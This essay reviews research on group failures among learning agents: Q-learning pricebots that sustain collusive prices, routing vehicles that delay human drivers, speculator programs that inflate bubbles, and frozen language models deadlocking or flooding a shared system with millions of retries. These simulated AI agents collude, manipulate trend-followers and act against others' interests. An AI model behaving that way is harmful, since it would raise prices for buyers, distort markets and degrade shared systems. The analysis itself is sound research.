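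$$Q = \pi_0 + \gamma\,\pi_1 + \gamma^2\,\pi_2 + \dots$$

Here $\pi_0$ is the profit expected now, $\pi_1$ the profit expected one step later, and so on. The discount $\gamma$ was 0.5 in the main examples, so the next step's profit counts half as much as the current one. The program improves its estimates from experience and charges the price with the highest total.

The two sellers have no costs, and the most each buyer will pay is spread evenly between 0 and 1. A quarter of the buyers check only one seller's price, and the rest compare both. If both sellers charged 0.5, the price a monopolist would choose, each would earn 0.125 on average, for a combined maximum of 0.25. The last column below gives their combined profit as a share of that maximum.

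| Two sellers | Average profits | Share of maximum |
|---|---|---|
| Both short-sighted | 0.0892 and 0.0892 | 71% |
| Q-learner and short-sighted | 0.1089 and 0.1076 | 87% |
| Both trial-and-error, with a fixed rule | 0.1127 and 0.1127 | 90% |
| Both Q-learners | 0.1254 and 0.1171 | 97% |

Against a short-sighted rival, the Q-learner undercuts in small steps until the rival's price falls below 0.196, then drops its own price straight to 0.037. The rival then does better by jumping back to 0.5, and the Q-learner undercuts it again near that price. The Q-learner briefly gives up some profit, but both sellers benefit from skipping the lower part of the price war.

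When two Q-learners compete, one cuts its price early, which makes the other return to 0.5, and neither price falls below 0.44. This ends most of the price war, which benefits the sellers but not the buyers, who pay nearly as much as they would to a monopolist. Prices stay this high even if neither program has learned to punish the other for undercutting, which is how learned collusion is usually explained.

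The substitution also introduced both learning and lookahead, since the Q-learners do both and the programs they replaced do neither. In *Foresight-based pricing algorithms in agent economies*, Tesauro and Kephart (2000) separated the two by giving pricing programs foresight without learning. Even the smallest amount of lookahead could reduce or end the price wars. The trial-and-error sellers in the table, like Greenwald and Kephart's programs that had no information about rivals, avoid most of the damage without looking ahead. Learning is therefore one of several ways to limit the damage.

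Learning may prevent price wars better than limited foresight does. *Pricing in Agent Economies Using Multi-Agent Q-Learning* tested three model markets and found that learned policies reduced or eliminated price wars compared with policies that looked only a short way ahead. Q-learning is guaranteed to find the best policy against a rival with a fixed rule, but a planner that knew the rule and looked far enough ahead could compute the same policy.

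That guarantee no longer holds when both sellers learn, because each one's policy keeps changing the problem the other has to solve. With a strong discount on future profits, two Q-learners typically settled on similar policies. When future profits counted for more, they came close to an arrangement that clearly favored one seller, but their policies kept changing slightly. Kephart and Tesauro (2000), in *Pseudo-Convergent Q-Learning by Competitive Pricebots*, point out that this near-solution has no counterpart when only one program learns. In this market, these small changes did little harm to the sellers' profits.

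### Commuters that learn together

In traffic, the same difficulty can spoil an arrangement that already works. Psarou, Akman and colleagues (2025), in *Autonomous Vehicles Using Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Routing Decisions*, simulated 22 drivers who choose each day between a short road without priority and a longer road with priority. The average trip takes 53.1 seconds if all of them take the short road and 65.9 seconds if they all take the longer one. Both states are equilibria, and simulated human drivers stay in whichever one they reach.

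When the researchers replaced one driver with a learning vehicle, every method they tried quickly found the best road. When they replaced ten drivers, two of the seven methods they tried, IPPO and MAPPO, found the best road after thousands of simulated days. Vehicles using the other five were still choosing roads almost at random after 8,000 days.

In tests after training, the five unsuccessful methods lengthened the average trip from 53.1 seconds in the good equilibrium to between 67 and 72 seconds, longer than in the bad equilibrium, where everyone takes the longer road. The twelve remaining human drivers were delayed too, although they had not changed their behavior. With some methods, problems began with as few as three to five learners.

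The two successful methods did worse when the human drivers could also adapt. If drivers could switch roads with a probability of 10 per cent, the group left the good equilibrium, and the average trip rose to 70 seconds with IPPO and 72 with MAPPO. The learning vehicles and the adapting drivers were each responding to behaviour that the other group was about to change.

Learning clearly added harm here, because fixed drivers would have kept the good equilibrium, although they would have kept the bad one too. When IPPO and MAPPO started from the bad equilibrium, they also left the average at 65.9 seconds, since no vehicle gains by being the only one to change roads. Psarou and colleagues use the example to argue for caution about training vehicles on real streets. The network is deliberately simple, though, and the failure of five methods does not show that every method would fail.

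A larger simulation by members of the same group gives a more mixed result. *Collective Autonomous Vehicle Routing Needs Social Awareness for Coexistence with Human Drivers* (Psarou, Rams and colleagues, 2026) simulates 1,035 vehicles on part of the street network of Ingolstadt, a German city, with four possible routes for each trip. Simulated human drivers spent 300 days settling on their routes. Learning vehicles then replaced 40 per cent of them and trained for 10,000 days to shorten their own trips. The results come from the final 100 days, when the learning vehicles' policies no longer changed.

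The learning vehicles' travel times were 3.7 per cent shorter than those of the drivers they had replaced, but travel times rose by 1.7 per cent for the remaining drivers, who were the majority. Overall, travel times fell by 0.5 per cent.

The researchers then changed the goal and kept the learning. They gave vehicle $i$ the reward

$$r_i = -e_i - \beta\, m_i$$

where $e_i$ is its own travel time and $m_i$ is the extra time it causes everyone else. They found $m_i$ by rerunning the same day without that vehicle. With $\beta = 0.1$, the other drivers' delay fell from 1.7 to 1.1 per cent, and the learning vehicles did no worse than before. The overall saving grew to 0.9 per cent. Like the toll on Braess's link, the reward makes a driver count the delay it causes others. But doubling $\beta$ to 0.2 wiped out the extra saving, because the learning vehicles lost more than the human drivers gained.

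The burden of considering others can also fall on a few vehicles. When only the tenth of learning vehicles with the most influence on traffic received the new reward, their trips became 0.2 per cent longer than before the change to learning vehicles. The selfish learners' trips were 4.2 per cent shorter, so a passenger who could choose between the two settings would have good reason to pick the selfish one.

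*Impact of Collective Behaviors of Autonomous Vehicles on Urban Traffic Dynamics* (2025) replaces a third of drivers with learning vehicles. It likewise finds that the effect on others varies greatly with the behaviour the reward encourages, which makes it hard to blame learning itself. In the Ingolstadt simulation, the vehicles also replaced people who chose partly at random, so some of their advantage may have come from choosing more consistently. A fixed route finder might take the same roads and delay the same people. The simulated humans also kept the same habits after the vehicles arrived, whereas real drivers would probably change their routes.

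### Games that do not settle

These examples don't show whether a group fails to settle because of the learning method or because of the situation. Pangallo, Heinrich and Farmer (2017) studied this question in *Best reply structure and equilibrium convergence in generic games*, using thousands of simulated encounters between two players. They first worked out what would happen if the players took turns, each always making the best response to the other's last move. They call this a simple learning rule, but the rule never changes, so a program that follows it has a fixed policy.

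Such players can repeat the same cycle of moves forever. Suppose a security robot checks one of two gates each night, and a burglar tries one of them. The robot's best response is to check the gate the burglar last used, and the burglar's is to use the gate the robot last left unchecked. If they take turns reconsidering, they keep switching gates forever. In other games, some pair of moves is an equilibrium, and players who reach it stay there.

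Many games contain both. If $C$ is the number of moves each player has in such cycles and $n_1$ is the number of stable pairs, the predicted chance that play does not settle is

$$\mathcal{F} = \frac{C}{C + n_1}$$

The formula, which has no term for learning, gives a predicted chance of 2/3 for a game with one stable pair and one cycle that uses two moves per player.

Pangallo and colleagues compared this prediction with six learning rules. Under one, a player repeats moves that have scored well. Under another, the player responds to the opponent's whole record, and under a third, the player tries to anticipate the opponent's next adjustment. They generated 1,000 random games with 20 moves for each player and ran each rule from 100 different starting points. They then grouped games with the same number and length of cycles and weighted the groups by size. For every rule, the prediction accounted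 for more than 75 per cent of the variation in how often play failed to settle.

They also found that cycles are very common in complicated, competitive games. With ten moves per player and a correlation of −0.7 between the two players' payoffs, 97.3 per cent of random games had at least one cycle. When the payoffs were unrelated and each player had 30 moves, 84 per cent had at least one cycle and 36 per cent had no stable pair.

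The prediction works for averages but can be wrong about a particular game. If two moves have almost the same payoff, a learner may choose the slightly worse one and escape from a cycle. Some learning rules can also settle on a fixed mixture of moves in games where no single pair of moves is stable. Other rules can fail to settle even in a game with no cycle, as five methods did in the network with 22 drivers. When rules failed to settle, their moves usually changed chaotically instead of following the cycle exactly.

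It is also unclear how much random games resemble real ones. People design markets and road networks, and some well-studied kinds of game have no cycles. Still, the result suggests that an engineer can learn a good deal about a group of learners by first running the system with simple programs that always make the best response.

Keeping the agents and changing the structure can have an even larger effect. In *Best-response dynamics, playing sequences, and convergence to equilibrium in random games* (Heinrich, Jang and colleagues, 2021), players always make the best response, and only the order in which they move changes. In large games, they almost never reach an equilibrium if they take turns in a fixed order, but almost always reach one if the order is random, provided there is an equilibrium in which each player sticks to a single move.

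When agents move in a fixed order and play returns to an earlier position at the same point in that order, everything that followed must repeat. A random order gives the group a chance to leave such a loop, but only if the loop has a way out, so it would not help the robot and the burglar. The order hardly matters in some kinds of game, including potential games, in which any series of improving moves must eventually end. Standard models of selfish routing are potential games, so their drivers reach an equilibrium whether the order is fixed or random, though everybody's trip may be slow.

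### Left alone, worsened or removed

The table sorts the comparisons by what happened when learning agents took the place of simpler ones.

| Effect of learning | Failures | Main weakness of the comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Left alone | Blocked doorway and chasing after coins | Each agent learned by itself |
| Largely left alone | Endless movement in games with cycles | The games were random |
| Worsened | Loss of the good equilibrium among 22 drivers | Two of the seven methods eventually recovered it |
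| Worsened for some | Delays to human drivers in Ingolstadt | A fixed route finder might cause them too |
| Reduced | Price wars and the random traders' wrong prices | The Q-learners also looked ahead |

Much of this pattern depends on what each agent can learn from its own results. A price war lowers a seller's profit, and one seller can shorten it by changing its own policy, so a program that learns from its profit has a reason and a way to do so. The agents at the doorway never met each other in training, so they had no chance to learn about the problem. Among the 22 drivers, each vehicle had a record of its own trips, but the other learners kept changing their choices, which made that record a poor guide to the next day. In Ingolstadt the learning vehicles measured their own trips correctly, but the delay to other drivers persisted because the selfish reward didn't include it. More training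 on the same reward would give them no reason to reduce that delay.

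## Which group failures need learning?

A fixed pricing program punishes a rival for undercutting only if somebody programmed it to, but a learning program might learn to do so by trial and error, even though its owner asked only for profit. This possibility is the strongest reason to think that learning adds failures of its own. Economists have mostly studied it with Q-learners, the kind of program that shortened the price wars in IBM's simulations.

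### Two Q-learners and a forced price cut

In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020) had two Q-learners repeatedly set prices in a simulated market. Each could charge one of 15 prices and stored only the last price charged by each learner. There are 225 possible pairs of last prices, so each learner kept a table with 225 rows, one for each pair, and 15 columns, one for each price it could charge next. The entry $Q(s,p)$ estimates the discounted profit from charging price $p$ when the last prices were $s$.

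After each period the program corrects a single entry. If it charged $p$, earned $\pi$ and now faces the prices $s'$, then

$$Q(s,p) \leftarrow (1-\alpha)\,Q(s,p) + \alpha\,\big[\pi + \gamma \max_{p'} Q(s',p')\big]$$

In the main experiment the learning rate $\alpha$ was 0.15 and the discount $\gamma$ was 0.95. Suppose the entry is 6.00, the program earns 0.32, and the best entry in the new row is 6.20. The bracket is then 6.21, and the entry rises to about 6.03. The other 3,374 entries do not change.

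The program has to explore by charging random prices to find out what happens, and otherwise it charges the price with the highest entry. In the main experiment, the chance of a random price started at 100 per cent and fell to about 2 per cent after a million periods.

Each unit cost the sellers 1, and their products were similar but not identical. Two sellers who each made the best response to the other's price would end up charging about 1.47 and earning 0.223 each per period. Sellers who acted as one monopolist would charge about 1.92 and earn 0.337 each. Calvano and colleagues measured where the learners ended up between these two outcomes:

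$$\Delta = \frac{\bar\pi - \pi_N}{\pi_M - \pi_N}$$

In this formula, $\bar\pi$ is the learners' average profit, $\pi_N$ the competitive profit and $\pi_M$ the monopoly profit. Over 1,000 runs, $\Delta$ averaged 85 per cent, which corresponds to a profit of about 0.32 per seller. It was 64 per cent with three sellers and 56 per cent with four.

To find out what kept prices up, Calvano and colleagues waited until the programs had stopped changing, forced one to undercut the other for a single period, and then let it choose freely again. In runs where both programs had settled on 1.78, the other program responded by charging about 1.54, whatever the size of the cut. Both prices then climbed back, usually within five to seven periods. The cut lowered the forced program's discounted profit by 3 to 4 per cent on average.

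Nobody had programmed this price war. Most of the extra profit also disappeared when the programs had no memory or gave little weight to the future, as we would expect if the threat of a price war kept prices high. With $\gamma$ at 0.35, $\Delta$ was only 16 per cent.

### Punishment or poor exploration?

A program can also charge high prices because it never tested low ones properly. Suppose it tries a low price early on, while its rival is still choosing at random, and the rival happens to charge even less. The program earns little and lowers its estimate of how profitable that price is. If it then explores less and less, it may never discover that the same price would now earn a good profit.

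Several economists think something like this explains the results. *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence* (Lopes de Moraes and De Losso, 2026) reviews their work. Abada and Lambin (2023) traced high prices to the way the programs explored. Asker, Fershtman and Pakes found that prices fell to the competitive level when short-sighted programs also updated their estimates for prices they had not charged. Hansen and colleagues got high prices from learners that could not punish anyone. *Online Optimization Algorithms in Repeated Price Competition* cites another study in which Q-learners that explored enough did not collude.

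Lopes de Moraes and De Losso then tested the punishment. They trained 1,024 pairs of Q-learners in Calvano and colleagues' market, switched learning off, and saw the same price war when they forced one program to cut its price. But when they forced one program to raise its price to the monopoly level, the other also responded with a price war in 960 of the 1,024 pairs. Epivent and Lambin had already noticed this response. A punishment rule may respond to any departure from the agreed price, but one that also punishes price increases isn't obviously there to deter cheating.

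The return to high prices is also weaker evidence than it looks. In 914 pairs, all 225 possible starting points led to the same final prices or the same cycle of prices, so the programs would have returned to them after any disturbance. Calvano and colleagues had reported a similar pattern and read it as a robust return to cooperation. They also found that after a small forced cut, both programs cut further before recovering, which they thought a merely mechanical return would not explain. The further cuts are suggestive but not decisive, because a stable system can move further from its resting point before returning to it.

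A single-period price cut did not pay in 92 per cent of pairs, as in the original experiment. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso then computed the best possible plan against each frozen program, allowing for its reactions. That plan raised profit by 17.5 per cent on average, which is their most damaging result. They think a real deterrent would have made such a plan unprofitable, and that prices stay high because neither program ever tries one.

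Calvano and colleagues had concluded that the finished programs offered little scope for exploitation, after their check found an average loss of only 0.2 per cent. The two results are compatible if, as Lopes de Moraes and De Losso read it, the earlier check tested a single step away from the usual prices, because a plan of many steps can be profitable even when no single step is.

The average price rose 67 per cent of the way from the competitive level to the monopoly level when the programs had trained together, but only 13 per cent when they came from different runs. A finer set of prices also weakened the effect, from 64 per cent of the way with 15 prices to 23 per cent with 200.

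Some newer evidence supports the punishment reading. Frick (2026), in *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing*, used a more modern learning method with continuous prices. In 36 per cent of his simulations, the programs learned punishments that made one-period price cuts unprofitable. In the rest, such a cut typically gained only hundredths of a per cent. However, these figures cover only one-period cuts, and the Q-learners also mostly passed that test but failed against longer plans.

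The experiment in *Delegate Pricing Decisions to an Algorithm?* (2025) gives a cleaner example. In simulation, its Q-learner settled on a rule of cooperating with a rival that cooperates and punishing a deviation for one period. Participants then received the finished rule, which no longer changed. So learning can produce a genuine punishment that keeps working after the learning has stopped.

A programmer could also have written that rule directly. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso wrote such rules by hand for their own market, and the rules fitted into the same 225-row table that the Q-learners had used. An agent can therefore run a collusive rule without learning. Learning matters because it can produce a collusive rule that nobody intended, and because an owner who has never read the table may not know the rule is there.

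The dispute about exploration matters more for how to remedy these high prices than for whether they need learning. On either account, nobody specified the high prices, and two programs that simply made the best response to each other's last price would have ended up near 1.47. Better learning might bring prices down if poor exploration is to blame, but it might keep them up if the punishment is real.

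### What petrol margins can show

In the best-known field study of pricing software, which Harrington cites, margins at German petrol stations rose only where all the competing stations had adopted the software. Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024), who describe the study in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, had no list of which stations used the software, so they inferred adoption from abrupt changes in how stations set their prices.

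The pattern in the margins fits learned collusion, but fixed rules could also produce it. Suppose a program raises a station's price by five cents each morning and withdraws the increase if the station across the road hasn't followed within ten minutes. It also immediately matches any increase by that station. If a manager sets the other station's prices and checks for changes twice a day, he will nearly always react too late, so the increase fails. If both stations run the program, every increase succeeds. Margins therefore rise only when both stations adopt the program, even though it doesn't learn.

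Even a slow rise in margins over many months would not prove that the programs were learning. The stations' owners might be adjusting settings, or the software company might be sending out new versions.

Slow learning is another reason for doubt, at least about simple Q-learners. In one typical setting, Calvano and colleagues' programs needed 850,000 periods on average to settle. A station that changes its price ten times a day would take more than two centuries to reach that point. Frick's programs can reach high prices within 50,000 periods, which would still take almost 14 years. A company could shorten this by training its software in simulation or by pooling data from many stations. To find out, an investigator would need the software, or at least successive versions of it, to check whether the same market conditions led to different prices a year apart.

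### Speculators that inflate a bubble

In a simulated financial market, both strategy and poor learning limited trading. *AI Trading in Financial Markets* (Goldstein, 2026) describes research by Goldstein, Winston Dou and Yan Ji in which Q-learners act as speculators with private information about an asset's value. If they all trade heavily on this information, they move the price against one another, so they would earn more as a cartel by trading less.

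The Q-learners did trade less in many of the simulated markets, for reasons that depended on the amount of random trading. With little random trading, they learned that a price beyond a certain threshold would set off aggressive trading by the others, so they limited their own trades. When there was a lot, they avoided trading heavily because it had led to a few bad outcomes. Goldstein calls the first mechanism "artificial intelligence" and the second "artificial stupidity". The learners did not collude at intermediate levels of random trading. Both kinds of collusion make the market less liquid and its prices less informative.

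The same researchers also studied manipulation in a market where some investors follow trends, buying after the price rises and selling after it falls. Suppose good news raises an asset's value from $100 to $110. Speculators who know this buy together until the price passes $110, and the trend-followers then buy because the price has risen. The speculators sell to them at, say, $120, and the price falls back to $110. The trend-followers have lost money by following a fixed rule, and the market has had a bubble that the news did not justify.

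Such a scheme is harder to sustain than high prices in a shop. *Financial Market Fragility in the Era of AI Planning* (Dou, 2026) identifies two obstacles. Once a large bubble has formed, each speculator gains by selling before the others. If no large bubble forms, the others have little means of punishing a speculator who abandons the scheme. Yet the simulated speculators found a way to sustain the scheme without communicating, and they made the market much more fragile when trend-following was strong.

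The researchers attribute the bubbles to planning. In Goldstein's account, the ordinary Q-learner only reacts to past outcomes, while the programs that created bubbles also had a structure for anticipating how events would unfold. The ordinary Q-learners did not create bubbles, so reactive learning was not enough to produce them in this market. But the planning programs also learned from experience, so the comparison does not show what planning would do without learning.

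A planner that never learned could probably do the same if given a correct model of the market. Dou's paper derives the coordinated bubbles mathematically, as an equilibrium, before turning to simulations. People manipulated prices this way long before they had software, although Goldstein points out that traders have usually needed to communicate to do it together. Learning lets programs discover the scheme without being given a model or told to manipulate prices.

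Goldstein thinks the results should carry over to real markets because AI agents, unlike human volunteers, do not know that they are in an experiment. But the results also depend on assumptions about the rest of the simulated market, including its trend-followers, and a real trend-follower who keeps losing money may stop.

### Learning that never settles

Learning can also go wrong by never coming to an end. Sato, Akiyama and Farmer (2002) showed this with rock-paper-scissors, in which the only equilibrium is for both players to choose each move a third of the time. Their players adjust by a simple form of reinforcement learning. A move that earns more than the player's current average becomes more likely, and a move that earns less becomes rarer. If $x_i$ is the probability of move $i$, $u_i$ what it earns against the opponent's current mixture, and $\bar u$ the player's average, then

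$$\frac{dx_i}{dt} = x_i\,(u_i - \bar u)$$

Suppose a win earns 1, a loss costs 1 and a tie counts for nothing. A short calculation shows that these players cannot reach the equilibrium unless they start there. Dividing by $x_i$ and adding up the three moves gives

$$\frac{d}{dt}\,\ln(x_1 x_2 x_3) = u_1 + u_2 + u_3 - 3\bar u = -3\bar u$$

The three earnings add to zero because each of the opponent's moves beats one move, loses to another and ties with the third. The opponent's average is $-\bar u$, so the same sum for the opponent's probabilities $y_1, y_2, y_3$ is $+3\bar u$. The two sums cancel, so the product $x_1x_2x_3\,y_1y_2y_3$ never changes. This product is $1/729$ at the equilibrium and smaller everywhere else, so players who start away from the equilibrium never reach it.

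The result also holds if one player gains from a tie exactly what the other loses. According to *Stochastic Evolution Dynamic of the Rock–Scissors–Paper Game*, Sato and colleagues found that the path in these games can be simple or complicated depending on where the players start, and that it can be chaotic. When it is chaotic, a tiny difference in the starting probabilities grows until the later play is completely different, so nobody can forecast it far ahead.

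This chaos does little damage. *Heterogeneity, reinforcement learning, and chaos in population games* notes that each player's average earnings over time are still what they would be at the equilibrium. The paper also describes a worse case in which agents with closely aligned interests adjust in fixed-size steps. Their play can also become chaotic, and they then do worse on average than at the equilibrium because they keep failing to coordinate and waste the resources they share.

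Learners are less likely to reach a stable result when there are more players. *The prevalence of chaotic dynamics in games with many players* (Sanders, Farmer and Galla, 2018) studied learners in complicated games with random payoffs and found that the range of settings that lead to a stable result shrinks towards zero as the number of players grows.

Instability is still a weaker argument than collusion for the importance of learning, because it can also arise without learning. The robot and the burglar cycle forever under fixed policies of always making the best response, and Huberman and Hogg's programs can behave chaotically because their information is old. Learning does cause the movement in rock-paper-scissors, in the sense that two programs with a fixed one-third chance of each move would stay at the equilibrium, but many other fixed programs would never have been at the equilibrium.

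It is also uncertain whether this happens outside small models. Hammond and colleagues wrote in 2025 that, to their knowledge, nobody had seen such dynamics in frontier AI systems. *Ex Machina* later compared Q-learners with language models as investors in a simulated mutual fund, where those who stay can lose if many others take their money out. Q-learners tended to leave too early, which made the fund more fragile. Language models behaved more as theory predicts, but they differed in what they expected of one another and so coordinated less well. Neither the Q-learners' bias nor the language models' disagreement amounts to a cycle or chaos.

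### When owners drop the losers

The equation for the rock-paper-scissors players also describes a population in which each program is fixed but owners switch between programs. Let $x_i$ be the share of the population that runs program $i$. If owners copy programs that earn more than average and abandon those that earn less, the shares follow the same equation.

An invented market shows how far this can go. Its sellers offer the product from the pricing examples, which costs them 20 dollars and which a monopolist would sell for 60. Each month, they meet in random pairs. Some run a matcher, a program that starts at 60 and copies any lower price. The others run an undercutter, which beats the other seller's price but never goes below cost. Two matchers stay at 60 and earn 800 dollars each, while any pair with an undercutter soon ends up at 20 and earns almost nothing. Every seller also makes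 200 dollars a month from other goods.

Suppose that a tenth of sellers begin as matchers, and that after each month the programs spread in proportion to what their owners earned. Matchers then average 280 dollars in the first month against 200 for undercutters, so their share rises to 13 per cent:

| Months passed | Share of matchers | Average price |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 20.40 |
| 2 | 19% | 21.49 |
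| 4 | 48% | 29.28 |
| 6 | 91% | 53.44 |

Prices hardly change for the first two months, and by the sixth month most buyers pay 60 dollars. Each program would still respond to a given price exactly as it did at the start, but a record of average prices alone would look just like one from programs that had gradually learned to collude.

The resemblance extends to several kinds of learning. *Replicator-mutator dynamics of Rock-Paper-Scissors game* (Chakraborty, Agarwal and Chakraborty, 2023) starts from two models of individual learning and one of learning from others, and adds occasional mistakes to each. In the limit, all three lead to the equation above with an extra term for the mistakes. Its solutions include cycles and chaos, though mistakes can also suppress the chaos and lead the players to the equilibrium. So a population of fixed programs could in principle show the same instability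 as learning agents if their owners kept replacing them.

Selection also bears on the dispute about Q-learners. Calvano and colleagues argue that programs which grossly fail to optimise would be "dismissed quickly", so regulators need worry only about high prices that programs set for good reasons. But two programs that both overlook a profitable price cut earn more than two that compete hard, so an owner who judges software by its profits would keep them. Owners would have a reason to switch only if somebody introduced a program that found the cut and profited from it.

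An investigator could compare old and new copies of each program to tell whether the programs had learned or only the mix of them had changed. The distinction may matter less to a regulator, because a ban on programs that learn while in use would still let owners choose between fixed ones.

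## Where do language models with frozen weights belong?

A ban on programs that learn while in use would not apply to most language models, because developers normally freeze the weights before release. Models that book meetings or edit code can still adapt in context, since whatever happens during a task goes into the text they read next.

A program around the model assembles this text from instructions and a record of events so far. The model's next action $a_t$ is then a random draw:

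$$a_t \sim \pi_\theta(\,\cdot \mid c,\, h_t)$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the weights, $c$ for the instructions and $h_t$ for the record at step $t$. Learning in the full sense would change $\theta$, whereas in-context adaptation works through $h_t$, which grows at every step.

A group of language models with frozen weights can fail because of how the agents interact, what training put into their weights, or what they have read. A substitution test can partly separate these causes by changing the interaction structure, the model or the record the agents read, while keeping the other two fixed. Instructions are hard to classify because they are text, but the owner writes them in advance, much like a rule in a hand-written program.

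### Five models at a table

*DPBench* (Hasan and BusiReddyGari, 2026) tests language models on the dining philosophers problem, in which each philosopher needs both adjacent forks to eat. Five copies of one model play the philosophers. At each step, every copy reads whether its two forks are free, then takes the left fork, takes the right fork, puts down what it holds, or waits. If two copies reach for the same fork, the lower-numbered copy gets it. A copy with both forks eats automatically and releases them. Each copy receives instructions to avoid deadlock and eat as much as possible, but no explanation of how to do so.

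The researchers tested five models from 2025 and a program that picks actions at random, running each 20 or 30 times for up to 30 steps. They also tried a version in which the philosophers act one at a time.

| Agent | Deadlock, all acting at once | Deadlock, one at a time | Meals per step, all acting at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 13.3% | 0% | 0.30 |
| GPT-5.2 | 25% | 0% | 0.45 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 55% | 60% | 0.46 |
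| Grok 4.1 | 70% | 25% | 0.44 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 76.7% | 0% | 0.27 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 90% | 0% | 0.15 |

Random choice does well here because the philosophers need to differ. Suppose each one independently reaches left with probability $q$ at the first step, and right otherwise. The chance that all five reach the same way and deadlock at once is

$$q^5 + (1-q)^5$$

The chance that the copies block one another is about 6 per cent if they toss coins, 59 per cent if $q$ is 0.9, and 90 per cent if $q$ is 0.98. So copies of a model with a strong habit will usually block one another, even though each draws its action at random.

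Deadlock rates do not fully describe how well a group did. GPT-5.2, Claude and Grok all ate more than the random program, and the difference in deadlocks between GPT-5.2 and random choice could be due to chance. Hasan and BusiReddyGari also count some runs that reached the time limit as deadlocks. They attribute Claude's 60 per cent deadlock rate to this, because in those runs it spent about 36 per cent of its actions waiting. A group can also avoid deadlock and still do badly. When Gemini's philosophers acted one at a time, they never deadlocked but averaged fewer than two meals for the whole table in 30 steps.

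### The protocol or the model?

Hasan and BusiReddyGari conclude that the protocol around a model, not the model's capability, determines whether a group deadlocks. Their main evidence comes from changing one condition at a time for Gemini 2.5 Flash, with all agents acting at once.

| Change | Deadlock | Meals per step |
|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | 0.15 |
| Memory of the last three steps | 85% | 0.15 |
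| One round of messages before each action | 87% | 0.14 |
| Three rounds of messages | 0% | 0.56 |
| Five rounds of messages | 5% | 0.53 |
| Advice to predict what neighbours will do | 5% | 0.59 |
| Advice to wait now and then | 0% | 0.28 |
| An ordering rule | 0% | 0.73 |
| Ten philosophers instead of five | 10% | 1.11 |

With three rounds of messages, the agents could announce their plans, read their neighbours' plans and revise their own before anyone moved. They then did what they had announced 76 per cent of the time. This in-context adaptation helped only when the structure gave agents time to revise, because a single round let them announce plans but not resolve clashes. Remembering earlier steps made no detectable difference.

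The ordering rule tells even-numbered philosophers to take the right fork first and odd-numbered ones the left. Philosophers 0 and 1 then reach for the same fork first, so one of them holds no fork and a circular wait cannot form. All 20 runs apparently produced the same 22 meals, which suggests that the model followed the rule as exactly as a hand-written program would. The philosophers also divided the meals less evenly than in any other condition.

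These results are good evidence that deadlocks among frozen models can be cured without changing their weights, but weaker evidence that the model does not matter. Under identical conditions, GPT-5.2 deadlocked in 5 of 20 runs and Gemini in 27 of 30. The researchers then tested nearly all the changes on Gemini because it had the most room to improve. The only other model they tried at the larger table was Llama, whose deadlock rate fell from 77 to 17 per cent. Twenty runs without a deadlock are also compatible with a true rate of up to 16 per cent.

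An instruction to follow an ordering rule is closer to a new program for the philosophers than to a change of protocol, because it alters what each agent does with what it sees. Adding more philosophers may have had a similar effect. If Gemini's deadlocks came from all the copies independently reaching the same way, and the copies kept this habit, doubling their number would lower the deadlock rate only from 90 to about 81 per cent ($0.9^2$), but the rate fell to 10 per cent. The instructions state how many philosophers there are, so the model may have chosen differently because that number changed.

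Having the agents act one at a time is a fairer test, since it changes the structure and the researchers tried it on every agent. The effect depended on the model. Deadlocks vanished for four of the six, fell from 70 to 25 per cent for Grok, and did not fall for Claude.

Part of the researchers' conclusion holds up well, because general capability does seem to be a poor guide to coordination. *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (2026) tested eight models, each in groups of ten copies, on a task that requires sharing information. The models' results did not track their general capability, and they failed in different ways. GPT-5-mini, for example, submitted its work at the right times but answered only 45 per cent of the other copies' requests. The choice of model therefore matters, but scores on ordinary tests do not show which one to choose.

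### One training run

In *Reward and Behavioral Measures of LLM Coordination in Dining Philosophers*, Hasan and BusiReddyGari (2026) found no clear benefit from training a model on the task. They trained Qwen3-14B, a small model with public weights, by reinforcement learning on 96 short runs, froze it again and compared it with the original. At a table of five, the trained model's average reward was 0.09, compared with 0.13 for the original, and it deadlocked in 90 per cent of runs, compared with 87. The differences in reward at tables of five, ten and fifteen were all well within what chance would produce (p-values of 0.66, 0.42 and 0.77).

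The reward itself makes this result hard to interpret. The formula was

$$r = r_{\text{nd}} + 0.5\,r_{\text{thru}} - 0.3\,r_{\text{fair}} - 0.1\,r_{\text{idle}}$$

where $r_{\text{nd}}$ is 1 if the run has no deadlock, $r_{\text{thru}}$ is the number of meals per philosopher per round, $r_{\text{fair}}$ measures how unevenly the philosophers ate, and $r_{\text{idle}}$ is the share of actions spent deliberately waiting. A table where nobody eats can therefore score a full point. Mistral-Small 24B averaged 0.83 without producing a single meal. For Claude Opus 4.7, which ate the most, meals added about 0.05 to the reward and their uneven distribution took away 0.06. A program that learned to maximise this reward would have little reason to eat.

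The experiment therefore provides little evidence about whether training could teach models to share forks, and Hasan and BusiReddyGari do not judge the method by one training run. The other models in the study again differed widely in the same arrangement. Claude Opus 4.7 and Grok 4.2 deadlocked in 10 per cent of runs and GPT-5.4 in 53 per cent.

### Similarity that nobody designed

Copies of a hand-written program behave alike because they follow a rule that its maker can read, but copies of a language model can also agree on things that nobody specified. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes an experiment in which 30 agents running on the same model started building a computer game at the same moment. Each could open a branch, a separate line of work on the shared code, under any name, and 18 chose "mvp-game-loop". In a writing workshop where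 the agents could choose any subject, several agents across several runs called their first story "The Cartographer's Last Commission".

The shared names are strong evidence of similarity from shared training, because almost any other name would have worked as well. The same tendency to make similar choices can do more damage when agents compete for something scarce. Anthropic asked agents to manage queues of jobs for a system with limited bandwidth. With no other way to coordinate, the agents set up small programs that tried to submit jobs 30 times a second. In one run they made 2.4 million requests, and the system accepted 117, or about one in 20,000.

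The system's structure clearly contributed to this flood, since the agents had no way to take turns and nothing stopped them from asking again. Simple retry programs can overload a server in a similar way. Shared training may explain why so many agents chose the same aggressive remedy, but testing this would require repeating the run with a mix of models or with hand-written programs. Anthropic expects agents in ordinary use to behave less uniformly than in these experiments, because they will have different backgrounds and will not all be Claude models.

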